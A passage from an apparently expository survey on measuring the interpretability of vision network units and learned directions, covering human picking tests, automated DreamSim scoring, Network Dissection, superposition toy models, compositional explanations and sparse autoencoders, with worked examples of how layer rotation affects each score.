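With photographs as examples, viewers picked correctly 92% of the time for units in GoogLeNet. With synthetic images, which an algorithm had optimised to activate the unit as much or as little as possible, they picked correctly 82% of the time. Without any examples, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who knew about CNNs did no better than others.

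This test can detect a unit for the corners of rooms, which Network Dissection cannot, because viewers only have to see what the examples share. However, accuracy fell to 73% when viewers saw only one strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones. Several viewers said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

Borowski and colleagues designed the test to be as easy as possible, so 92% is close to an upper limit on how well the examples explain a unit. They chose the new photographs from the extremes and averaged the activation map over the whole image, so viewers did not have to know where the unit was active. They warn that the test doesn't show whether such examples are useful for other purposes, such as comparing CNNs.

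### Nine networks with similar scores

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) nevertheless used the test to compare nine networks. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and included vision transformers, networks trained on 400 million captioned images, and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images. The researchers randomly selected 84 units from each network, and 30 people judged each unit.

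The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but viewers scored around 80% on all of them when the examples were photographs. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Viewers scored no higher on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, and they scored lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. Zimmermann and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so the study may have missed smaller ones.

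This differs from the Network Dissection ranking, in which ResNet and DenseNet have many more unique detectors than GoogLeNet. Both results can be right, because Network Dissection counts the concepts in a layer, while the viewers' score is an average over units.

The scores of around 80% also depend on extreme images. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two ResNet-50s with less extreme new photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to understand in the original test were not necessarily easy to understand in the harder ones. Viewers therefore seem to understand only a small part of what a unit does.

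### Replacing the viewers with a similarity measure

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore has DreamSim make the choice instead of people. DreamSim is a model that rates how similar two images are, and it was trained partly on human similarity judgments.

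Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new image q and a set of examples E. The strong and weak examples are E⁺ and E⁻, and the new images are q⁺ and q⁻. The method calculates

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.40. Then D is (0.60 − 0.30) − (0.35 − 0.40) = 0.35. A positive D means the method would match the images correctly. A sigmoid converts D into the probability of a correct choice, and the unit's score is the average probability over 20 pairs of new images. The only adjustable number sets how quickly the probability changes with D, and Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it to human scores for 5% of the units.

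Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had earlier used a similarity measure based on AlexNet's features, which worked less well than DreamSim. It predicted human choices fairly well for early layers of a ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71, but less well for later layers. With DreamSim, the correlation with human scores was 0.98 across network averages and 0.80 across individual units. The 0.80 correlation is about as high as possible, because each unit's human score comes from only about 30 answers and is therefore noisy.

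Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the method's predictions. In GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they found the 42 untested units with the highest automated scores and the 42 with the lowest, and showed them to 236 new participants. The participants did better on the high-scoring units than on random units, and worse on the low-scoring ones.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over $1 billion with human viewers. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units scored about the same in every network, so most of the difference between networks came from the worst units. Some networks had a distinct group of units with scores only slightly above chance.

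Among the 835 networks, the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores (correlation about −0.5), so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. The same pattern appeared while a ResNet-50 was training. Its average score rose to around 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that networks first learn simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replace them with complex ones that are harder to recognise.

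The score was above chance even before training, and the examples suggest that many of the untrained units depended on colour. A unit can therefore score well if the images that activate it most strongly look alike in any way. If those images are all blue, it can score as high as a unit that detects dogs.

Wider layers tended to have higher scores, as one would expect if units represent fewer things each when there are more of them. But width also varies with depth and architecture, so this doesn't establish that widening a given layer would raise its scores. Scores also rose with depth over most of a network, then fell in the last tenth.

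### Viewers who beat chance without useful examples

Colin and colleagues found a flaw in the picking test. If the weakly activating examples all show corn and one of the new photographs also shows corn, a viewer can choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

To measure the effect, they kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th of 50,000, which give little or no information about what activates the unit. Viewers were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Both figures are significantly above 50%.

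In the 2023 comparison of nine networks, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 above its own, which reverses the ranking. But ViT-B/32 had more room to improve because its baseline is lower. As a share of the distance between baseline and 100%, the gains are 58% for ResNet-50 and 57% for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. The control is good evidence that small differences in raw scores should not be given much weight, but weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

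The automated method also compares each new image with the weakly activating examples, so it probably has the same flaw. Without a baseline for each of the 835 networks, it is hard to tell how much of the correlation with accuracy comes from differences in how well elimination works.

### Asking people to point and describe

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that people cannot answer by elimination. They tested features from six vision transformers. The features are directions, rather than single units, found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a representation from a few active entries of a large dictionary.

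The researchers took 559 ImageNet photographs from different categories and, for each photograph, selected the three features that mattered most to a linear classifier's prediction. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps of where it is active in those photographs. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

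In the pointing task, participants click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and m the corresponding share for the average heatmap value. The score is

- 0.5 · p/m if p is below m,
- 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

For example, if 70% of the pixels are below the average, a click that beats 91% of the pixels scores 0.85, and one that beats 35% scores 0.25.

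Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but this is the score for clicking on a pixel of average value. Clicks spread evenly over the image would average 0.75 − m/2, which is 0.40 in this example. A feature active in one small area usually has a high m, so random clicks score lower for it than for a diffuse feature. People also don't click randomly, since they may favour the main object in a photograph whatever the feature is. A control with uninformative examples would help here too.

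In the describing task, participants say in a short phrase what the feature represents. One score measures how well the phrase fits the feature's strongest image regions, using CLIP to compare text and images. Unrelated text-image pairs score 0.19 on average. A second score measures how similar participants' descriptions are to each other. Participants also rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

The table gives the results, with pointing scores multiplied by 100. ViT-S is smaller than the other networks. The last four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for use in many tasks.

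| Model | Learned from | Pointing | Fit of description | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

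All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on pointing and on both measures of description. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement. Asking people whether a feature seems clear is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they understand it.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a second heatmap method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4 and its lead over CLIP from 6.3 to 1.6. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind. The description scores do not use the heatmaps in the same way and show the same overall gap, so the heatmaps alone are unlikely to explain it.

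The study scores autoencoder features, so it doesn't show how well single units match concepts. An autoencoder trained on a rotated copy of a layer could learn the same features equally well, along rotated directions. A rotation that removes 80% of a layer's unique detectors might therefore leave the pointing and describing scores unchanged.

### Accuracy and how locally a feature is active

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is largely independent of performance. None of their correlations between the two was statistically significant, but most were sizeable and negative:

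| Compared with | Pointing | Fit of description | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation (outlining objects) | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping regions of the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| How local the activity is | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The measured value of −0.48 is not significant, but it is compatible with true values from roughly −0.93 to 0.54, so there could still be a substantial link with accuracy in either direction. It is also close to the correlation of about −0.5 found in a study of 835 networks, though that study scored single units with a different test.

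The strongest correlations were with locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measure it on a scale from 0 for equal activity everywhere to 1 for activity at a single pixel. A feature that is equally active at 25 of 100 pixels and inactive elsewhere scores 0.56, and one that is equally active at only 4 scores 0.89. Local features give people something definite to point to or name, so they don't have to guess what large regions have in common.

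However, the 2023 study of nine networks found no reliable relationship between how localised a unit's activity was and how well viewers understood it. This may be because viewers picked between whole images, which doesn't require knowing where the unit is active. Another possible reason is that the 2023 study compared individual units, whereas Colin and colleagues compared averages for six models, which may differ in other ways that affect interpretability. For example, pointing scores were also higher for models that more closely matched people's judgments of broad similarity between objects (a correlation of 0.84). Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six models are too few to separate the two influences.

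### What labels and viewers each miss

Label-based scores depend on a list of concepts, while viewers' scores depend on the examples and the task. The two can therefore disagree about the same unit, as one would expect in these cases:

| Unit | Network Dissection | Picking between two images |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the corners of rooms | Low score or a wrong label, since Broden has no such concept | High score if the examples clearly share corners |
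| The fifth lamp detector in a layer | Adds nothing to the number of unique detectors | Can score as high as the first |
| Responds to wheels | Overlap distinguishes wheels from the road beneath them | Viewers can succeed by looking for cars |
| Responds to horses and dogs | Gets one label and counts for one concept | Viewers can match a horse to the horse examples without finding a common theme |

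Viewers' scores may also be less sensitive to rotation than IoU is. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activate a random direction often look alike, and viewers use that resemblance to pick an image. A high score would then be weak evidence that the unit axes are special. Running the picking test on both units and randomly rotated directions from the same layer would show whether this is the case.

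Neither approach covers a unit's full range of activity. Oikarinen and colleagues' correlation method does, but it still needs a proposed description to test.

Researchers could also check how closely the two kinds of score agree on individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues published human scores for 767 units in their nine networks, and each convolutional unit's score could be compared with its highest IoU. Units with high human scores but low IoUs would point to concepts missing from Broden, while units with high IoUs but low human scores would have labels that fit the pixels but don't help people predict what the unit does.

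## When a concept is spread over several units

A one-to-one match between units and concepts can fail in two ways. Several units may represent a concept together, so that none of them outlines it well alone. Or a unit may be polysemantic, meaning it responds strongly to unrelated concepts, such as cars and cats. The two problems often occur together, but they don't have to. If three units each detect a different type of lamp and nothing else, the layer spreads "lamp" over three units, none of which is polysemantic.

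Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) distinguishes the two and points out that units can be polysemantic even in a network with random weights.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer with two units has to store three features: lamp, wheel and stripes. It can give each feature its own direction, 120° from the other two.

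| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Stripes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The layer's output is the sum of the directions of all the features present. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each unit's output by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the two products and applies a ReLU. If only a wheel is present, the sum is 1 for wheel and −0.5 for each of the other two features. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the next layer recovers all three features perfectly from two units.

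The readings are wrong only when more than one feature is present. If an image contains a lamp and a wheel, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, their directions cancel and every reading is 0.

Network Dissection could find at most two concepts here, because unit 1 responds most to lamps and unit 2 to wheels, which leaves no unit for stripes. If the layer is rotated by 180°, unit 1 becomes polysemantic because it responds equally to wheels and stripes.

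Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two features are present with probability 3p²(1 − p), and the total squared error of the three readings is then 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. All three are present with probability p³, and the total squared error is then 3. The expected error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give lamp and wheel a unit each and always guess p for stripes, which has an expected error of p(1 − p).

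| Chance that each feature is present | Error with a unit each for two features | Error with three features sharing two units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 33.3% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

Sharing units among features gives a lower error than leaving some features out when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. As the probability p that a feature is present falls, the error from leaving it out falls in proportion to p, but the error from features that share units being present together falls roughly in proportion to p².

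In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

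The ReLU is essential. For a version without it, Elhage and colleagues give an approximate formula for the loss:

Σ I_i(1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j(W_i · W_j)²

Here W_i is the direction of feature i and I_i is its importance. The first sum is the loss from features that the network fails to store. The second, over all pairs of different features, is the loss from overlap between their directions. Every overlap adds to the loss, so storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers it. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds no loss as long as only one feature is present, which is why the 120° arrangement works.

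Visual features are often sparse. For example, most positions in an image contain no dog's head. High-dimensional layers can also fit far more nearly perpendicular directions than the plane, because the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of units. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe two opposing forces in a real network, a privileged basis that tends to align features with units and superposition that pushes them out of alignment.

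They also say it is very unclear how far the toy results generalise. One difference that matters for CNNs is that conv5 has no negative activations after a ReLU, so two activation vectors there can never have a negative overlap. The following layer would have to use a negative offset to remove small positive overlaps, which also worked in the toy models.

### Weighted combinations of units

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how much better several units represent a concept than one does. They binarised each unit's map with the 0.5% threshold from Network Dissection. For each concept, they then learned one weight per unit and marked a pixel as the concept if the weighted sum of the binary maps was positive. They compared this combination with the single unit that had the highest IoU on the training images, scoring both on separate validation images.

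They also tested whether a weighted sum of the units' average activations could predict if an image contained the concept at all. The table gives the share of Broden concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single unit in an ImageNet-trained AlexNet.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
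| Detecting it in an image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

For some colours, the combination of units scored up to four times as high as the best single unit. Most of the cases where the combination did worse seem to be training failures rather than evidence that one unit is enough. Of the 133 concepts that it detected less well than the best single unit in conv5, 103 had at most 20 positive training images.

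The number of units needed varied by task and category. In conv5, outlining worked best with about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Detection levelled off at around 15 units for scenes and by 50 for most other categories.

Part of the gain in outlining comes simply from covering more positions. The 0.5% threshold limits a single unit's IoU with large concepts, whereas eight units together can cover up to 4% of positions and 128 can cover up to 64%. This probably explains much of the result for colours, which are the largest concepts in Broden. The detection task avoids this problem because it has no activation threshold, but its single unit was the one with the largest weight in the combination, which may not be the best unit on its own.

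Fong and Vedaldi also compared supervised networks with self-supervised AlexNets. Combining units improved results by a factor of 2 to 4 in the supervised networks and 5 to 6 in the self-supervised ones. The larger gain suggests that Network Dissection finds few object detectors in self-supervised networks partly because some concepts are present but spread over more units.

*Net2Vec* also reports how many concepts share a unit. About 15% of conv1 units outlined at least 20 concepts each better than any other conv1 unit did, while some units were not the best for any concept. This is limited evidence that units are polysemantic, because the 682 concepts outnumber the conv1 units by more than ten to one, which makes sharing inevitable, and the best unit for a concept can still be a poor match. A unit that matches several labels may also detect a single concept that Broden doesn't label. For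 example, a conv5 unit that was active on sheep, horses and cows appeared to detect the torso of a farm animal.

For 82% of concepts in conv5, units with a higher IoU had significantly larger weights in the combination. The unit that Network Dissection labels "dog" is thus probably a large part of the layer's representation of dogs, but not all of it. On many photographs of dogs, the best single unit never exceeded its threshold, so it missed the dog entirely.

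### Logical combinations of concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the single unit and made the description more complex. A description can combine Broden concepts with AND, OR and NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The number of possible formulas is too large to check them all, so the search proceeds in steps:

1. Score every single concept by its IoU with the unit and keep the best ten.
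2. Extend each of these with another concept, using AND, OR or AND NOT.
3. Score the new formulas and again keep the best ten.
4. Repeat up to a maximum length.

For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. One unit's single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields reached 0.17, so the unit evidently detects sports grounds in general.

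Some increase is guaranteed, because a longer maximum length only adds formulas to choose from. The formulas themselves are more informative. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and judged 31% of them polysemantic. The other 88 units fell into three groups:

- 50 detected something that the words in the formula clearly shared, such as towers or bathrooms.
- 28 detected a visual pattern that the words did not name. One had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and responded to vertical rails.
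- 10 detected a narrower version of a Broden concept, such as water that isn't blue.

Network Dissection would therefore underrate many units that have a clear meaning. But a high IoU with a formula doesn't imply a single meaning. Suppose a unit is active over 5,000 pixels, half on horses and half on lamps, and each concept covers 10,000 pixels. Its IoU is 2,500/12,500 = 0.20 with either concept and 5,000/20,000 = 0.25 with "horse OR lamp". The formula describes the unit better, but the unit scores higher because it is polysemantic. IoU with a formula measures how well people can describe a unit, not how closely it matches one concept.

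Mu and Andreas also compared each unit's IoU with the network's accuracy on the images where that unit was active. The correlation was 0.31, so units with better descriptions tended to be active when the network was right. IoU accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, and the correlation doesn't show that alignment improves accuracy. For example, a unit for toilets might have a high IoU and be active mainly in bathrooms, which are easy to recognise.

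The same correlation was −0.60 in a language model that classified whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Short formulas there mostly captured shortcuts, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. Units that people can describe well can therefore contribute to a network's errors.

Such formulas can still use only the concepts in the vocabulary. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user supply any list of concepts, which a segmentation model then outlines. The user can later change the list and rerun the search. They also split each unit's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and find a formula of up to three concepts for each range, whereas Network Dissection describes only the top 0.5% of activations.

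The experiment covered 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. For the strongest activation range, the average IoU was 0.079 with the open vocabulary and 0.070 with regions marked by people. For the weakest range, the figures were 0.212 and 0.219. The open-vocabulary method is thus about as good as human marking where human marking exists, and it also works on images that nobody has marked. Weak activations probably cover much more of each image, which makes a large overlap with common concepts easier to reach, so their higher scores don't mean that weak responses are clearer.

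### Replacing units with learned directions

Both methods start with something known, either a list of concepts or the units themselves. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a new set of directions from the layer's activations, without labels. If h is the activation vector at one image position, it computes

z = σ(W(h − c) + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder W turns h into a code z, which usually has many more entries than h. The function σ can be a ReLU. The decoder D rebuilds h as a weighted sum of the columns of D, which form the dictionary. Each column is a direction in activation space, and each entry of z gives the strength of one direction. Training fits W, D and the offsets b and c by minimising the squared error |h − ĥ|² while keeping most entries of z at zero, either by penalising their size or by allowing only a fixed number of nonzero entries.

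In the example with lamp, wheel and stripes, the dictionary would need three columns, one for each feature direction. If the rows of W are the same directions and the offsets are zero, a wheel produces the code (0, 1, 0). The two units together stored three features, and the autoencoder has replaced them with three entries that each have one meaning.

Sparse coding was developed before it was applied to neural networks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), neuroscientists in the 1990s split natural images into sparse components and found that the results resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Older methods usually searched for the code for each input separately, which is too slow for large models. The encoder instead computes each code in one step.

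Recovering more features than a layer has units is possible only under certain conditions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) summarises these conditions from compressed sensing. If at most k of n features are active at once, the layer needs on the order of k ln(n/k) units, and it must mix the features in a way that roughly preserves the distances between sparse inputs. With 1,197 features and 5 active at a time, k ln(n/k) is about 27. The true requirement is some multiple of that, so a layer of 256 units could plausibly be large enough.

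But these conditions do not ensure that people can understand the recovered directions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this for vision models. A language model received captions of image patches with an entry's activations, generated a description of what the entry represented, and used it to predict the entry's activations on other images. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. Standard measures, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error and the sparsity of its codes, correlated neither with this score nor with one another, so whether the entries make sense has to be tested separately.

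### Whether people find learned directions clearer

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) directly compared single units with learned directions. They used the picking test in three experiments with 481 participants. The researchers chose 80 units from a ResNet-50 and 80 from a VGG-16. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most strongly, learned a dictionary of ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and tested the direction that was most often the strongest.

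The first experiment used ordinary weakly activating examples. In the other two experiments, the researchers chose weakly activating examples from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones, which made it harder to succeed by elimination.

| Network | Weakly activating examples | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
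| ResNet-50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Viewers did better with learned directions than with units in every experiment, and the advantage grew with depth. Class scores were also about as sensitive to the directions as to the units in ResNet-50, and slightly more sensitive to the directions in VGG-16.

The choice of directions also changed the ranking of the networks. ResNet-50 was clearly easier to understand than VGG-16 when measured with learned directions, but the two were practically tied when measured with single units.

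This is good evidence that a layer contains directions that are clearer than its individual units. It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from finding features in superposition. The procedure selected a dominant pattern among images that already activated the unit, which would favour coherent examples even if the unit had one broad meaning. Scoring random directions as well would help answer this. Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries for the whole layer to future work.

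In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020, last revised 2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared AlexNet's units with principal components, the perpendicular axes of greatest variance. The 22 participants saw a row of images ordered by activation and a shuffled version of it, and had to choose the row that changed coherently. In every layer, they did better on average with principal components than with units.

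Dey and colleagues found that 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variance in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, while reaching the same share with individual units took 2,782. In most layers, removing the leading components also reduced accuracy more than removing the units with the highest variance. The variance comparison always favors principal components, because no other set of perpendicular axes of the same size can capture more variance. It shows that a short list of units gives an incomplete account of this layer, but not that principal components match concepts. There also cannot be more principal components than units, so they cannot give each feature its own axis when features are in superposition.

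Klindt and colleagues used K-means clustering, which groups images with similar activation vectors and gives one direction per group. They scored each direction by how similar its top five images were. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, cluster directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units, its principal components, and directions from a sparse autoencoder. When they added pairs of units together, most sums were harder to interpret than the clearer unit in the pair, but a fair number were easier. Interpretability improved least for units that were already clear.

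The same approach worked on brain recordings. In two datasets from macaque visual cortex, clusters were easier to interpret than single recording sites. In human fMRI data, clusters were easier to interpret than single voxels (small cubes of brain tissue), and they also matched better across people and recording sessions.

Clustering has an advantage on this measure, because it groups images with similar activations and the score is higher when the top images are similar. Klindt and colleagues found a gap between units and clusters even in untrained networks, so the gap alone does not show that training has placed concepts along those directions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* raises the same concern about automated scores for language models. Any claim about what a network has learned needs an untrained network as a control.

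### What rotation does to a dictionary score

Although rotation removed most of conv5's unique detectors, a sparse autoencoder trained on the rotated layer need not lose anything. Let the rotated activations be Qh. Replace the encoder W with WQᵀ, the decoder D with QD and the offset c with Qc, and leave b unchanged. The code is then

σ(WQᵀ(Qh − Qc) + b) = σ(W(h − c) + b) = z

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The reconstruction is QDz + Qc = Qĥ, and its error is

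|Qh − Qĥ|² = |h − ĥ|²

The codes are identical, so any penalty on them is also identical. Every autoencoder for the original layer therefore has a counterpart for the rotated layer with the same loss, and using Qᵀ instead of Q gives the reverse mapping. The lowest possible loss is the same for both layers, and their best dictionaries correspond one to one.

At the optimum, therefore, rotating the layer cannot change a score based on the codes. If an entry's activation map has an IoU of 0.2 with "lamp" in the original layer, its counterpart in the rotated layer has the same map and so the same IoU. Unlike a unit score, which measures whether a layer is already disentangled, a dictionary score measures whether it can be disentangled.

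Not every method that combines units has this property:

| Method | Effect of rotating the layer |
|---|---|
| Single units, with one label or a logical formula | The score can change |
| Net2Vec, outlining a concept | The score can change, because the method thresholds each unit before combining them |
| Net2Vec, detecting a concept with all units | None at the optimum |
| Principal components | None, because the components rotate with the layer |
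| K-means clusters | None if the starting points rotate too |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | The method may no longer apply |
| Sparse autoencoder | None at the optimum |

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* finds its directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes the activations as weighted sums of directions, with no negative values or weights. This suits a layer after ReLU, but a rotation produces negative activations, which such sums cannot represent.

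Training may not reach the optimum, or may reach different optima for a layer and its rotated copy. With plain gradient descent, an autoencoder that starts from the rotated weights WQᵀ and QD remains an exact counterpart of the original at every step. With Adam it generally does not, because Adam's updates depend on the unit axes. Random starting weights add more differences. To test whether the axes affect training, one could train several autoencoders on the layer and several on its rotated copy. If the scores differ more between the two layers than between repeats on the same layer, the training procedure works better with one set of axes.

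A dictionary can also help to measure alignment with units. Colin and colleagues calculated how much each learned direction d concentrates on a few of the layer's p units:

(√p − |d|₁/|d|₂) / (√p − 1)

Here |d|₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and |d|₂ is the length of the direction. In a layer of 256 units, a direction along a single unit scores 1, one spread evenly over 16 units scores 0.8, and one spread evenly over all 256 scores 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16.

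They interpret the lower value as a sign of more superposition in ResNet-50, but rotation also lowers this number. In the earlier example with 32 concepts and 32 perfect detectors, rotation spreads every concept evenly over all 32 units, so the score falls from 1 to 0 even though the layer still has a separate direction for each concept. A low value therefore shows that the learned directions do not align with single units, but it does not show why.

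Superposition can also distort comparisons of whole layers, even when rotation doesn't affect those comparisons. One common method compares two networks by how similar their activations are for every pair of images. Liu and colleagues show that if two layers compress the same n features into m units by independent random mixing, their expected agreement is roughly m/(m + n − 2). With 256 units and 1,197 features, that is only 0.18, although both layers represent the same features. Two layers that share only some of their features can score higher than this if they compress them less. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, comparing recovered features instead of raw activations gave close to perfect agreement, as long as the layer had enough units to recover them.

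### What each approach depends on

The unit basis comes with the network, so scoring units doesn't require training another model, and anyone who scores the same units on the same images with the same thresholds gets the same result. A researcher can also silence a unit and measure the effect directly. In a layer with a privileged basis, the alignment of concepts with units is a fact about how the network arranges its information, and a score that ignores rotation cannot detect it.

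A learned dictionary can cover concepts that no single unit matches, and separate concepts that share a unit. But its score depends partly on the dictionary's size and sparsity penalty. In the example with lamp, wheel and stripes, a dictionary with two entries has to leave something out, and a larger one might split "lamp" into table lamps and street lamps. A strong sparsity penalty can drop weak features, while a weak penalty can leave several features mixed in one entry. Chiaburu and colleagues cite a series of studies that found the learned concepts fragile or unstable.

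The number of unique detectors is especially sensitive to dictionary size, as it is to layer width. Comparing two networks by their dictionaries would require using the same number of entries and the same average number active at once, then repeating the training from several random starts. The reconstruction error should be reported with the score, since a dictionary can have clear entries and still miss much of what the layer represents.
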